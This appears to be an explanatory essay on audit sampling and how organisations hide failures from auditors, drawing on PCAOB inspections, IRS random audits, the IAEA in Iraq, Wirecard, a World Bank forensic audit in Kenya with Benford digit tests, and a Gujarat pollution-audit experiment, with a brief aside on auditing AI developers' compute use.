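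Too few projects are selected at random to measure any one firm's failure rate. After 12 clean results, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above about 22%. Pooling the three firms' results lowers the limit to about 8%, close to the 10% that inspectors found in the risk-based group. At this scale, random selection mainly makes it hard to predict which projects will be audited.

Inspectors also choose which parts of each audit to review, again mostly by risk. At Deloitte they looked at how the firm had checked revenue in 51 of the 64 audits. All three deficient audits involved revenue, and in one of them Deloitte's own sample for a business unit was too small. At KPMG, inspectors looked at revenue in 43 audits and found problems in one. They looked at "other assets" in only four and found problems in two. Those four may have looked suspicious beforehand, so this doesn't mean that half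 of KPMG's work on other assets is bad. It does show that an area inspectors seldom review can have more problems than the one they review most.

The overall results for 2025 cover parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the share of audits with serious deficiencies for each type of firm. The six US global network firms in the table include the Big Four.

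| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Rates differ between firms even within these categories. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) lists 5% for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG, but 34% for BDO USA and 33% for Grant Thornton.

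The true rates are probably lower than these if inspectors can identify the riskier audits, because most of the selections at the largest firms were risk-based. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young Limited Corp* (2026), which covers three audits by a small foreign firm, describes only risk-based selection.

Comparing years is also risky, because inspectors choose a different mix of audits each year. The PCAOB put the overall rate at 46% for 2023 and 39% for 2024 (Jha gives 38%), and it fell by more than a third the following year. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress ask whether the PCAOB changed its selection process between 2024 and 2025. At Deloitte, KPMG and Ernst & Young, inspectors made 48 risk-based and 12 random selections in both years, so a shift between the two methods can't explain the fall there. The published reports describe the risk criteria too broadly for an outsider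 to tell whether they changed. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says the regulator is still working out what produced the results.

The method may change again. In August the PCAOB (2026) posted discussion materials on an inspection approach informed by firms' quality control. If inspectors chose fewer audits at firms whose controls looked sound, random selections would matter more, because they would be the main check on whether those controls were sound.

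### How the US tax authority uses random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, uses random audits to learn which tax returns to target in its other audits. It chooses most of the returns it audits because something about them looks wrong. A computer formula called the discriminant function gives each individual return a score, and a high score means an audit is likely to change the tax owed. The IRS keeps the formula secret.

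A formula of this kind needs examples to learn from, and ordinary audits supply a biased set. A tax agency that audited only restaurants would learn a lot about which restaurants cheat but nothing about builders. If builders started to cheat more, the agency's records would not show it, and it would keep auditing restaurants with apparent success.

The IRS addresses this problem with its National Research Program, in which examiners check a stratified random sample of returns, including many that look unremarkable. Because the IRS knows each return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to estimate how much tax people across the country fail to report. It also uses the results to improve the formula, by looking at which features of a return went with underreported tax. The PCAOB's 12 random selections per firm are too few for either purpose.

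The main drawback is that examiners spend time on people who have done nothing wrong, and the audits burden those people too. The predecessor of the IRS's National Research Program had examiners go through returns line by line, and the IRS abandoned it in the 1990s after objections from Congress and the public. The National Research Program lets examiners use information the government already has, such as employers' wage reports, and question people only about what remains unclear.

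Random selection doesn't make examiners better at recognising evasion. Someone who hides income in a foreign account may pass a random audit as easily as a targeted one, and a formula trained on the results will treat the return as honest. The IRS adds an allowance for undetected income to its national estimates, but the allowance is less certain than the amount examiners found because it comes from a statistical model.

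### Splitting a budget between random and targeted checks

An organisation's auditor has far fewer checks to divide, and the best split depends on how far the auditor trusts the risk formula. In the imaginary organisation, the auditor has 30 checks. The auditor uses some on projects picked at random from the 40 flagged by the formula, and the rest on a random draw from all projects not yet chosen. If the formula works, the 40 flagged projects include 10 of the 20 failing ones. If the failure is of an unexpected kind, none of the 20 is flagged.

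| Targeted checks | Random checks | Failing projects found on average, if the formula works | Chance of finding any, if the formula works | Chance of finding any, if the failure is unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 7.5 | over 99% | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 5.4 | over 99% | 42% |
| 10 | 20 | 3.4 | 99% | 66% |
| 0 | 30 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |

If the formula works, the first ten targeted checks have a 96% chance of including a failing project, so further targeted checks add little to the chance of finding one. An auditor who needs only one case to open a wider investigation would therefore do better to use most of the remaining checks on randomly chosen projects. Of the four splits, ten targeted and twenty random gives the best overall chance of detection if the auditor thinks the formula is between about 42% and 95% likely to work. An auditor who was certain of the formula would be justified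 in using all 30 checks on flagged projects, but one who has never tested it against a random sample has little basis for that certainty.

An auditor who needs to find as many failing projects as possible, perhaps to recover money, has a stronger reason to target checks. When the formula works, an auditor who makes thirty targeted checks instead of ten finds more than twice as many failing projects. Even then, a few random checks are worth making, because without them the auditor cannot learn that the formula has stopped working.

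The auditor can improve the random part without adding checks by stratifying it, using the 20 random checks to draw one project from each department. If one department has all 20 failures and the formula has flagged none of them, a stratified draw is certain to find one, while an unstratified draw has a 66% chance. If the failures are spread evenly, one in each department, stratifying lowers the chance only slightly, to about 64%.

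A randomly chosen project that fails despite a low risk score deserves particular attention, because the formula misses that kind of failure. The auditor can then examine similar projects and revise the formula before the next audit. Later audits should still include some random checks, because the revised formula will also be based on failures that auditors have already seen.

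## What the auditor is not allowed to see

An organisation usually controls what its outside auditor sees. It supplies the list of projects, hands over the files, arranges the interviews and agrees the timetable, and it can use any of these to limit the audit. If the list is incomplete, the auditor cannot select the missing projects. If the organisation withholds records or keeps staff from speaking freely, the auditor may examine a failing project without recognising the failure. If time is too short, the auditor must examine fewer projects, which lowers the chance of selecting a failing one, or examine each less thoroughly, which lowers the chance of recognising a failure.

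### An incomplete audit list

Suppose the imaginary organisation leaves 10 of its 20 failing projects off the list. The auditor then draws 30 projects from the remaining 390, 10 of which are failing. The chance of drawing at least one failing project drops from 79.8% to 55.5%. At a recognition rate of 60%, the chance of detection drops from 61% to 38%. If the organisation leaves off all 20, the chance of detection is zero, even if the auditor examines every project on the list.

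| Failing projects left off the list | 30 projects examined | 60 examined | 120 examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 96% | over 99% |
| 5 | 70% | 92% | over 99% |
| 10 | 56% | 82% | 98% |
| 15 | 33% | 57% | 85% |
| All 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If 10 failing projects are missing from the list, an auditor can make up for the loss by examining 60 projects instead of 30, but cannot tell from the sample that any are missing.

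Careless omissions do much less damage. If a clerk accidentally drops 40 projects from the list, about two of the 20 failing ones will be among them on average. The share of failing projects on the list stays about the same, and so does the auditor's 80% chance of drawing one. The danger comes from omissions linked to the failure, as when a manager keeps a fraudulent project out of the central register. After a clean audit of 30 projects, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate, but only among the listed projects.

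### Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Each country declares its material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declaration. Iraq declared its civilian work and the IAEA routinely verified it, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States.

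In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council asked the head of the IAEA to oversee the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The inspections that followed revealed significant undeclared nuclear activities (Mayhew 2023). Kerr and Nikitin (2017), analysts at the US Congressional Research Service, describe an extensive covert programme that annual inspections of declared facilities had left "virtually undetected". Some of the work had gone on at the same sites, in buildings next to the ones inspectors were checking, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, so more visits to the declared buildings would not have helped.

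The *Review* attributes most of the failure to the IAEA's rules and some to the way the agency applied them. LLNL likewise notes that the IAEA had limited authority to look for undeclared activity. Habit also limited the inspectors, who assessed each facility separately and did not ask whether the country's nuclear work as a whole made sense.

The IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, an effort to detect undeclared activities as well as the diversion of declared material. PNNL, another US national laboratory, explains that the agency could introduce some of the new measures under its existing agreements, but others needed a new legal instrument. The IAEA's board approved that instrument, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. The IAEA (1999) says the strengthened system gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear programme, access to more places and better tools. One tool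 is environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect material from the surroundings and test it for traces of nuclear work. According to the blog An Unexpected Error, the Protocol allows this at undeclared sites and over wide areas, so inspectors are no longer confined to the places on the country's list.

When a country faithfully applies both the Protocol and its ordinary safeguards agreement, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, which covers undeclared material and activities too. It had done so for 72 countries at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. In sampling terms, the IAEA draws a conclusion about a whole country only if it has been able to look for things missing from the list.

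Countries can decline this scrutiny, because the Protocol is voluntary. It was in force in 129 countries in October 2017 (Kerr and Nikitin) and in 136 of the IAEA's 172 member states in early 2021, according to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank. Iran began applying it provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. Countries with something to hide have the most reason to stay out, so the totals understate how much the gaps in coverage matter. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, argues in a paper that suppliers should refuse nuclear exports to countries without the Protocol. It also recommends reviewing what countries must report, for example to add equipment that has both civilian and military uses.

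### Looking for projects that nobody listed

An auditor can check whether a list of projects is complete by starting from a record kept for another purpose and working back to the projects. Nearly every project costs money, so payments are the usual starting point, as in the PCAOB's example of unrecorded purchases. The auditor selects payments from the bank statements, asks which project each one was for, and looks for that project on the list. If a payment belongs to no listed project, the list may be missing one.

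Tracing payments to the project list can reveal projects missing from it, which sampling from the list cannot do. Suppose the organisation spends $100 million and leaves all 20 failing projects, which cost $5 million in total, off the list. An auditor who draws 60 of those 100 million dollars at random and traces the payment each belongs to has a 95% chance of finding at least one unlisted project. If only 10 are missing and they cost $2.5 million in total, the chance is 78%. Tracing a payment usually takes much less time than examining a project, so an auditor with a tight budget may do well to trace some payments before choosing any projects.

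Payroll records can also reveal undisclosed work. The auditor takes the names of everyone the organisation pays and asks which project each person works on. Electricity bills can reveal a site that the organisation describes as a warehouse but uses as much power as a factory. In a company that trains AI models, the auditor could compare the computer time its data centres logged with the time the listed training runs used. A large unexplained difference would suggest that a training run was missing from the list. However, outside assessors have mostly seen only what such companies agreed to show them.

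These checks can miss hidden projects. A manager can charge a hidden project's costs to a listed one, so that every payment appears to belong to a listed project. Comparing totals works only when the gap is larger than the ordinary error in the records. If electricity readings are accurate to within 5%, it will not reveal projects that use 2.5% of the power. Auditors should get records directly from whoever keeps them, such as the bank or the power company, because an organisation that edits its project list can also edit a copy of a bank statement.

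### Withheld records

When an organisation withholds the records of a listed project, the auditor at least knows that something is missing, but this helps only if the auditor follows it up. Suppose that whenever the auditor selects one of the 20 failing projects, its manager reports that the file has been lost. If the auditor replaces each lost file with another project, the audit will always be clean. If the auditor follows up each lost file as a possible failure, the chance of reaching a failing project stays at 79.8%. ISA 530 takes the stricter approach and counts a selected item as an error if the auditor can carry out neither the planned check nor a suitable alternative check on it.

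A refusal to hand over records is also evidence about the organisation. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a systemic failure at 20%, and thinks organisations with such a failure withhold records half the time and sound ones a tenth of the time. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the estimate from 20% to 56%. The forecaster would have to guess those two rates, since sound organisations also lose files and protect trade secrets. But unless sound organisations refuse just as often, people should be more worried after an audit in which records were refused than they were before it, even if the audit found nothing wrong.

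### KPMG's investigation of Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, the country's leading share index. In October 2019, after the *Financial Times* published allegations that some of Wirecard's revenue came from fictitious customers, the company's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes six months of work.

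The disputed revenues came from three outside partners that were supposed to process card payments for customers Wirecard had referred to them. Wirecard booked the customers' fees as its own revenue and paid the partners a commission. Most of the money the partners owed Wirecard never reached Wirecard's own bank accounts. According to Wirecard's books, the partners paid about €1 billion of it between 2016 and 2018 into accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard, as security against losses. To check whether the business was real, KPMG wanted to trace the transactions from the customers to the bank.

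| What KPMG asked for, for 2016 to 2018 | What it received |
|---|---|
| Transaction data from the partners' payment systems | Screenshots of totals |
| Contracts between the partners and the customers | Nothing |
| Statements from the bank holding the trust accounts | Balances confirmed by the trustee, with no individual payments |
| The real companies behind the customer names in the partners' statements | Nothing for those years, but lists for 2019 |
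| Evidence that Wirecard had vetted the trustee | Nothing |

KPMG could trace only €85 million of the partners' payments, which had gone into accounts at Wirecard's own bank. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019, and KPMG learned that it no longer answered requests. A new trustee took over, but KPMG could not establish where the money in the new trustee's accounts had come from.

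Other limits affected the whole investigation. Wirecard repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff and delivered some documents months late. Almost all the documents were electronic copies, and KPMG could not check their authenticity. Wirecard said its management board took no minutes. It gave KPMG a list of the board's resolutions, but later produced one that was not on the list. It also said there were no formal minutes of its meetings with the partners before 2018. Four days before KPMG finished its report, the German arm of Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Wirecard's accounts, supplied minutes for 2016 and 2017. KPMG did not check the authenticity of anything that arrived in those last days.

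KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenues existed. It blamed poor internal organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate.

KPMG did get full data for one month, December 2019. Wirecard supplied more than 200 million transaction records, which matched the partners' statements to within 0.017%. KPMG had not yet compared the records with actual payments or asked the customers to confirm them, and warned that its work was unfinished. The match shows little if the same people could have produced both the records and the statements.

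On 28 April 2020, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG's investigation had found no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) made the stronger claim that the revenues had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. KPMG had been unable to get the evidence, but Wirecard treated the investigation as if it had examined the evidence and found it sound.

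Seven weeks after KPMG delivered its report, Wirecard announced that EY could not get enough evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly in the trust accounts, and had found signs of false confirmations. Four days later, on 22 June, the board admitted that the money probably did not exist, according to BTW Media. Wirecard collapsed within days. A Munich court later declared its 2017 and 2018 accounts void.

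The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, opened in December 2022. In September 2026 the presiding judge said there were no indications that the partner business had ever existed, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Braun denies the charges and says the business was real but others diverted the profits. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

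If the judge is right, a larger sample of Wirecard's own records would not have settled the matter. KPMG needed evidence from banks and customers, and its most useful finding was the list of evidence it could not get.

### Qualified and disclaimed opinions

KPMG was carrying out a special investigation, so it did not have to give an opinion on Wirecard's accounts. An auditor of annual accounts must give one, or explain why not. The rules are in IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*. The newest Irish version, the Irish Auditing and Accounting Supervisory Authority's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), applies to accounting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026.

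When managers impose a limit that is likely to affect the opinion, the auditor goes through these steps:

1. The auditor asks the managers to remove the limit.
2. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee them, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence.
3. If there is no other way, the auditor judges how much the missing evidence could matter. If undetected errors could be material (large enough to matter to readers of the accounts) but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion.
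4. If the errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit. Where the law or practical obstacles prevent this, the auditor disclaims an opinion.

Errors are pervasive if they are not confined to particular parts of the accounts, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them. In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are sound "except for the possible effects" of the problem. In a disclaimer, the auditor states that there was not enough evidence to form any opinion. In an adverse opinion, by contrast, the auditor does have enough evidence and concludes that the accounts are materially and pervasively wrong.

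Suppose managers of one small department in the imaginary organisation withhold its accounts. If the department spends too little for errors there to distort the accounts as a whole, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion. If head office refuses to provide bank statements for any of the 20 departments, errors could be in any of them, and the auditor would have to withdraw from the audit or disclaim an opinion.

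The standard makes it harder for an organisation to present a limited audit as a clean one. The auditor must explain why the evidence was unavailable and may not soften a qualified opinion with phrases such as "subject to". An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not clear individual parts of them in the same report. In Ireland, auditors who leave a company must generally give the regulator, IAASA, their reasons within a month, so a quiet resignation does not hide the dispute.

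IAASA also notes that limits imposed by managers may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. Evidence can be unavailable for innocent reasons too, such as a fire destroying the records. At Wirecard the obstacle appeared to be outside partners, and a company with something to hide has reason to arrange for someone else to refuse the auditor.

The main weakness of these rules is that they apply only when the auditor knows evidence is missing. An auditor who asked for 30 files and received all 30 has no reason to qualify the audit opinion, even if the list they were chosen from omitted all 20 failing projects.

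### Staff who cannot speak freely

Employees may know about failures that don't appear in any file. They can tell an auditor that a certificate is forged, suggest which project to select, or mention a project that isn't on the list. An organisation can prevent this by choosing whom the auditor interviews, by having a manager sit in, or by making staff fear for their jobs.

The best-known figures on how frauds are discovered come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common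 source, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds in the study. Tips also uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024).

External auditors found far fewer frauds. In an older edition of the study, which covered more than 1,400 cases, they caught 3%, while 7% came to light by accident, The American Genius reports. New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General (2011) asked public-sector staff how their organisation had detected its most recent fraud, and external audit was the least common answer. Internal controls were the most common at 45%, ahead of internal tip-offs at 25%, so tips do not come first everywhere.

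These surveys count only frauds that someone discovered. The 2026 study covers only cases that fraud examiners investigated and closed between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares (2026). Nobody knows how the undiscovered frauds would change the shares. The 3% is also not the chance that an external audit detects a fraud, because many of the organisations may have had no external audit, and a tip may have ended some frauds before an auditor arrived. Auditors of annual accounts also look for errors large enough to distort the accounts, and the median loss in the 2026 study was only $104,000.

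Tips are common enough that an auditor who cannot receive them is at a serious disadvantage. Suppose that one employee in each of the organisation's 20 failing projects knows about the failure, and that each has a 10% chance of telling an auditor who offers a confidential way to do so. The chance of at least one tip is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. At 5% each, it is still 64%, slightly above the 61% chance from examining 30 projects at a recognition rate of 60%. If the organisation had left all 20 projects off the list used for sampling, the chance of a tip would be the same, but the sample would find none of the failures.

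This calculation assumes that the employees decide independently. If the organisation has just dismissed someone for speaking up, all 20 may stay silent. More people are likely to know about a systemic failure than an isolated one, but a single threat from head office can discourage all of them from reporting it. An auditor who receives no tips should therefore check whether staff knew how to send one and believed it was safe before treating the silence as reassuring.

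### Too little time

Suppose the auditor planned to spend two days on each of the 30 projects, but the organisation allows only 30 days in total. If the auditor examines 15 projects for two days each and the recognition rate stays at 60%, the detection probability drops from 61% to 37%. The auditor could instead keep all 30 projects and spend one day on each. If that halves the recognition rate to 30%, the detection probability is also 37%, because halving either the sample or the recognition rate halves the number of failures the auditor can expect to find.

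The better choice depends on what the auditor would learn on the second day. If one day gives a recognition rate of 45%, visiting 30 projects for a day each gives a 50% chance of detection and is the better use of the time. But if someone has forged the records and it takes a day just to obtain originals from a bank or supplier, a one-day visit might have a recognition rate of only 10%. The chance of detection then falls to 14%, and it is better to spend two days on each of 15 projects.

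An organisation can also reduce the time an auditor has to check documents by delivering them at the end of the audit, even if the official schedule stays the same. KPMG postponed its report when documents arrived in the final week, but still had no time to authenticate them. An auditor can guard against this by agreeing a delivery date in advance and reporting anything that arrives later as unverified.

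## Whether the auditor recognises a failure and reports it

An auditor with every record and enough time can still pass a failing project, either by missing the failure or by leaving it out of the report.

### Why a failing project can pass

Much audit work consists of comparing records, such as checking that an invoice matches the payment voucher and that both match the cashbook. This catches slips, because a clerk who mistypes a figure in one place rarely makes the same mistake in another, but it doesn't catch a manager who made up all three documents. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud in audits of accounts, warns of "sophisticated and carefully organised schemes" to hide theft, and notes that managers can override controls that otherwise seem to work. INTOSAI's *Guide to Data Mining as a Tool in Fraud Investigation*, written for government auditors, quotes both warnings.

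Genuine records can mislead too, if the auditor never looks at what they describe. The World Bank's *Forensic Audit Report* (2011) on a drought project in Kenya lists clinics that nobody used and butcheries that the health ministry had not certified. An auditor who read only the builders' invoices might have found them all in order. Training courses are harder to check, since a course in a remote village leaves nothing to visit two years later.

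Calling suppliers and visiting sites takes time, so an auditor with an hour for each project will rarely do either. An auditor chosen and paid by the organisation may also prefer not to look too closely.

### Many quick checks or a few thorough ones

Suppose the imaginary organisation's auditor has 60 working days, and the 20 failing projects contain either careless errors or forgeries, which take longer to expose. The table uses invented but plausible recognition rates for each kind of failure.

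| Days per project | Projects examined | Recognition rate, careless errors | Detection probability | Recognition rate, forgeries | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45% | 76% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 30 | 60% | 61% | 30% | 37% |
| 4 | 15 | 75% | 44% | 80% | 46% |

Quick checks are best for careless errors and thorough ones for forgeries. The chance of detection depends mainly on the number of projects checked multiplied by the recognition rate, so the best depth is the one that gives the most recognition per day. One-day checks give 45 percentage points of recognition per day for careless errors and 5 for forgeries, while four-day checks give 19 and 20.

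The 14% would fall to zero if all 20 managers used the same false certificate and a one-day check could never expose it.

Auditors often don't know what kind of failure to expect. They can check many projects quickly and then spend most of their time on the ones that look odd, but they will miss forgeries that look normal.

### The forensic audit of Kenya's Arid Lands project

The World Bank's investigators combined quick and thorough checks in this way when they audited the Arid Lands Resource Management Project, which paid for wells, classrooms, livestock and training in the driest parts of Kenya. The Bank put about $120 million into the project's second phase. In April 2009, after allegations of fraud, the Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency began a forensic audit, which is designed to find fraud and document it transaction by transaction.

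The project covered 28 districts. The investigators first chose the headquarters and 13 districts, but cut the districts to seven because there was too much work. They did not choose at random, and they left out six districts that had only recently joined. The places they audited accounted for about half of the project's spending between July 2006 and June 2008. The seven districts had about 28,000 transactions. The investigators planned to check every payment voucher, but later skipped most of those for 20,000 shillings (about $260) or less.

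The auditors first read each voucher with its supporting papers, and accepted the payment if the papers were complete and looked authentic. They sampled the doubtful payments for closer checking. They compared price quotations in the project's files with the suppliers' own copies, and looked for the same handwriting on quotations from supposedly different firms. They obtained bank statements and cleared cheques from the banks, and visited villages unannounced where they could.

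Bank records showed things that the vouchers did not. One district wrote cheques to the tax authority that were never presented, and someone withdrew matching sums from a cash machine. A community group received a grant to buy livestock, and 27% of it was withdrawn in cash the next day. The group bought the animals two months later, and its chairman could not explain the withdrawal. Investigators had heard that groups handed part of their grants back to district officials, but could not tell how common this was.

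The investigators classed 29% of the spending they reviewed, by value, as suspected fraud. In the seven districts alone, the share was 49%, and they considered another 17% questionable because papers were missing or the payment broke the rules. Among grants to community groups, 75% of the money was suspect, compared with 22% for training. There may have been less fraud in training, or investigators may have found it harder to prove that a course never took place.

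The method could overstate or understate losses. If one person on a training voucher had claimed allowances for two events on the same day, investigators counted the whole voucher, which overstates the money lost. But they accepted payments whose papers looked right at the first reading, so they would have missed good forgeries. They also left Kenya's authorities to decide whether anyone had acted dishonestly. *Detecting Corruption* (Ensminger and Leder-Luis, 2025) reports that a joint review with Kenyan government auditors confirmed the findings and that Kenya agreed to repay $3.8 million. The suspected fraud came to about $4.5 million at the exchange rate in the World Bank's report.

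### Whether ordinary audits had raised the alarm

Earlier audits had raised some concerns but missed the scale of the problem. Kenya's National Audit Office audited the project's offices every year, and the Bank's project manager sometimes hired the Nairobi branches of international firms to audit particular districts. The auditor of the 2007–08 accounts gave a qualified opinion. A June 2007 report on Tana River district by the Kenyan Treasury's internal auditors led to the replacement of key staff and an end to one type of grant. Tana River later had the smallest share of suspect spending of the seven districts. The internal audit may have helped, but one district is little evidence.

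*Qualitative Findings from the Arid Lands Project*, an appendix to Ensminger and Leder-Luis's paper, draws on interviews with people who knew the project. Interviewees described the yearly audits as mostly social visits by the same friendly auditors. A petrol station owner said project staff borrowed 200,000 shillings (about $3,000) from him before each audit to pay the auditors, and repaid him through inflated fuel bills. Interviewees said the private firms' audits were just as compromised. These are allegations, and the two researchers know of no prosecution that tested them.

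If the allegations are true, the main problem was that auditors did not report the failures they found. Project staff apparently worried less about punishment than about auditors using these findings to demand a bigger bribe. In that case, a larger sample or a better-trained auditor would have increased the bribe for a clean report without making the report more accurate.

### Tests on the digits of reported amounts

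Ensminger and Leder-Luis looked for made-up figures in the project's own reports, without visiting anyone. Their method relies on Benford's Law, which describes how often each digit appears in many kinds of naturally occurring numbers. The probability that a number starts with the digit d is:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of numbers should start with 1 and 4.6% with 9. An amount that starts with 1 has to double before it starts with 2, but one that starts with 8 needs to grow by only about 12% to start with 9, so amounts spend longer starting with low digits. The probabilities for later digits are closer to 10% each.

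People who invent numbers don't reproduce this pattern. In African censuses, where many older people guess their age, the digits 2 and 8 appear too often and 1 and 9 too rarely. The researchers found the same preferences in reports from the project's 11 arid districts. These reports list more than 4,300 amounts spent and the numbers of men and women who benefited. The researchers ignored the first digit, which a forger may leave unchanged, and the digits 0 and 5, which may come from honest rounding.

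They then looked for a motive. A careless clerk should make mistakes in either direction, but someone stealing money gains more by putting high digits in the places where they are worth more. The average digit in the ten-thousands place (10,000 shillings was about $150) was higher than in any of 100,000 simulated honest datasets. High digits were less common in the units, tens and hundreds places, as if the writers were compensating for the extra high digits elsewhere. The padding was worst in 2007, a presidential election year.

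Other tests looked for round or repeated amounts. One report from Tana River listed eight three-week training courses in different villages on the same dates, although the district had too few vehicles and trainers to run them all at once. Three had identical costs. At 100 shillings per person per day, food alone for the largest course would have exceeded every cost listed.

The researchers ran ten tests on each district and counted a failure only if chance would produce the result less than once in 200 times. The table compares the number of tests each district failed with the combined share of suspected fraud and questionable spending that the forensic audit found there. AfriCOG (2013), a Kenyan governance group, tabulates these shares by district.

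| District | Suspect or questionable spending | Digit tests failed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wajir | 75% | 7 |
| Isiolo | 74% | 6 |
| Samburu | 68% | 6 |
| Garissa | 62% | 6 |
| Tana River | 44% | 3 |

The correlation is 0.93, but with only five districts the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.26 to nearly 1. The correlation also depends heavily on one district, Tana River. All 11 districts failed at least three tests, so there was no honest district on which to measure how often the method raises a false alarm. The researchers' simulations partly fill this gap. In one, the test on all digits after the first flagged the three districts with manipulated data and cleared the three honest ones.

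Auditors who use such tests should run them separately on each office that reports figures. The first digits from all 11 districts combined fitted Benford's Law, but 7 of the 11 districts failed when tested alone. Different people favoured different digits, and their preferences cancelled out in the combined figures. The tests for rounding and repetition compare each district with the others, so they would miss a habit that was equally common in every district.

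Data tests also can't detect a fraud that left no trace in the data, as INTOSAI points out. If a village group received the full grant and then handed back a quarter in cash, the recorded amount would have normal digits. The tests are more useful for deciding where to send investigators, since they cover every reported amount at little cost. Mandera failed eight tests, more than any other district, but the World Bank's investigators never audited it.

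### Auditors of polluting plants in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit, and most choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement. Before the experiment, auditors had good reason to be lenient, because a plant could hire someone else the next year. Competition had also driven the average price down to about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably never took the measurements they reported.

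The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for new rules, and the rest kept the old system.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineering colleges measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later.
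- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

To check audits under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of those plants without telling the auditors. They found that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

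About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, probably because the regulator punishes extreme violations most severely.

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks started together, with a fee almost twice the old price. A regulator that could afford only one of these changes would not know which to choose. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and without an adequate fee, the auditor could not afford to measure anything. They have some evidence that accuracy pay helped further in the second year, but this pay was not randomised, because all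 the auditors under the new rules became eligible at once.

The results also don't distinguish auditors who measured the pollution and lied from those who never measured it. The remedy may be similar, since both practices save the auditor trouble and please the client. If a developer chose and paid the assessor of its AI systems, the assessor would face the same temptation.

### Measuring the recognition rate

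Organisations can estimate the recognition rate by having a second team repeat part of the audit more thoroughly, as the colleges did in Gujarat. The second team should re-examine a random selection of projects, including ones that the first auditor passed. If it finds ten failing projects and the first auditor reported six of them, the estimate is 60%. This measures recognition and reporting together, unless the second team can also read the first auditor's notes.

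The 29% from Gujarat is a share of all audits, not only those at plants that broke the limit, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the recognition rate. If half of the plants were over the limit, auditors would have missed 29 of every 50 violations, a recognition rate of 42%.

Repeat audits need large samples when failures are rare. If 5% of projects are failing, the second team has to re-examine about 200 projects to find ten failures. The estimated recognition rate will also be too high if both teams miss the same kinds of failure. Suppose 20 projects are failing, ten with crude forgeries that anyone would notice and ten with forgeries that neither team can detect. Both teams find the same ten, which gives an estimate of 100% when the true rate is 50%.

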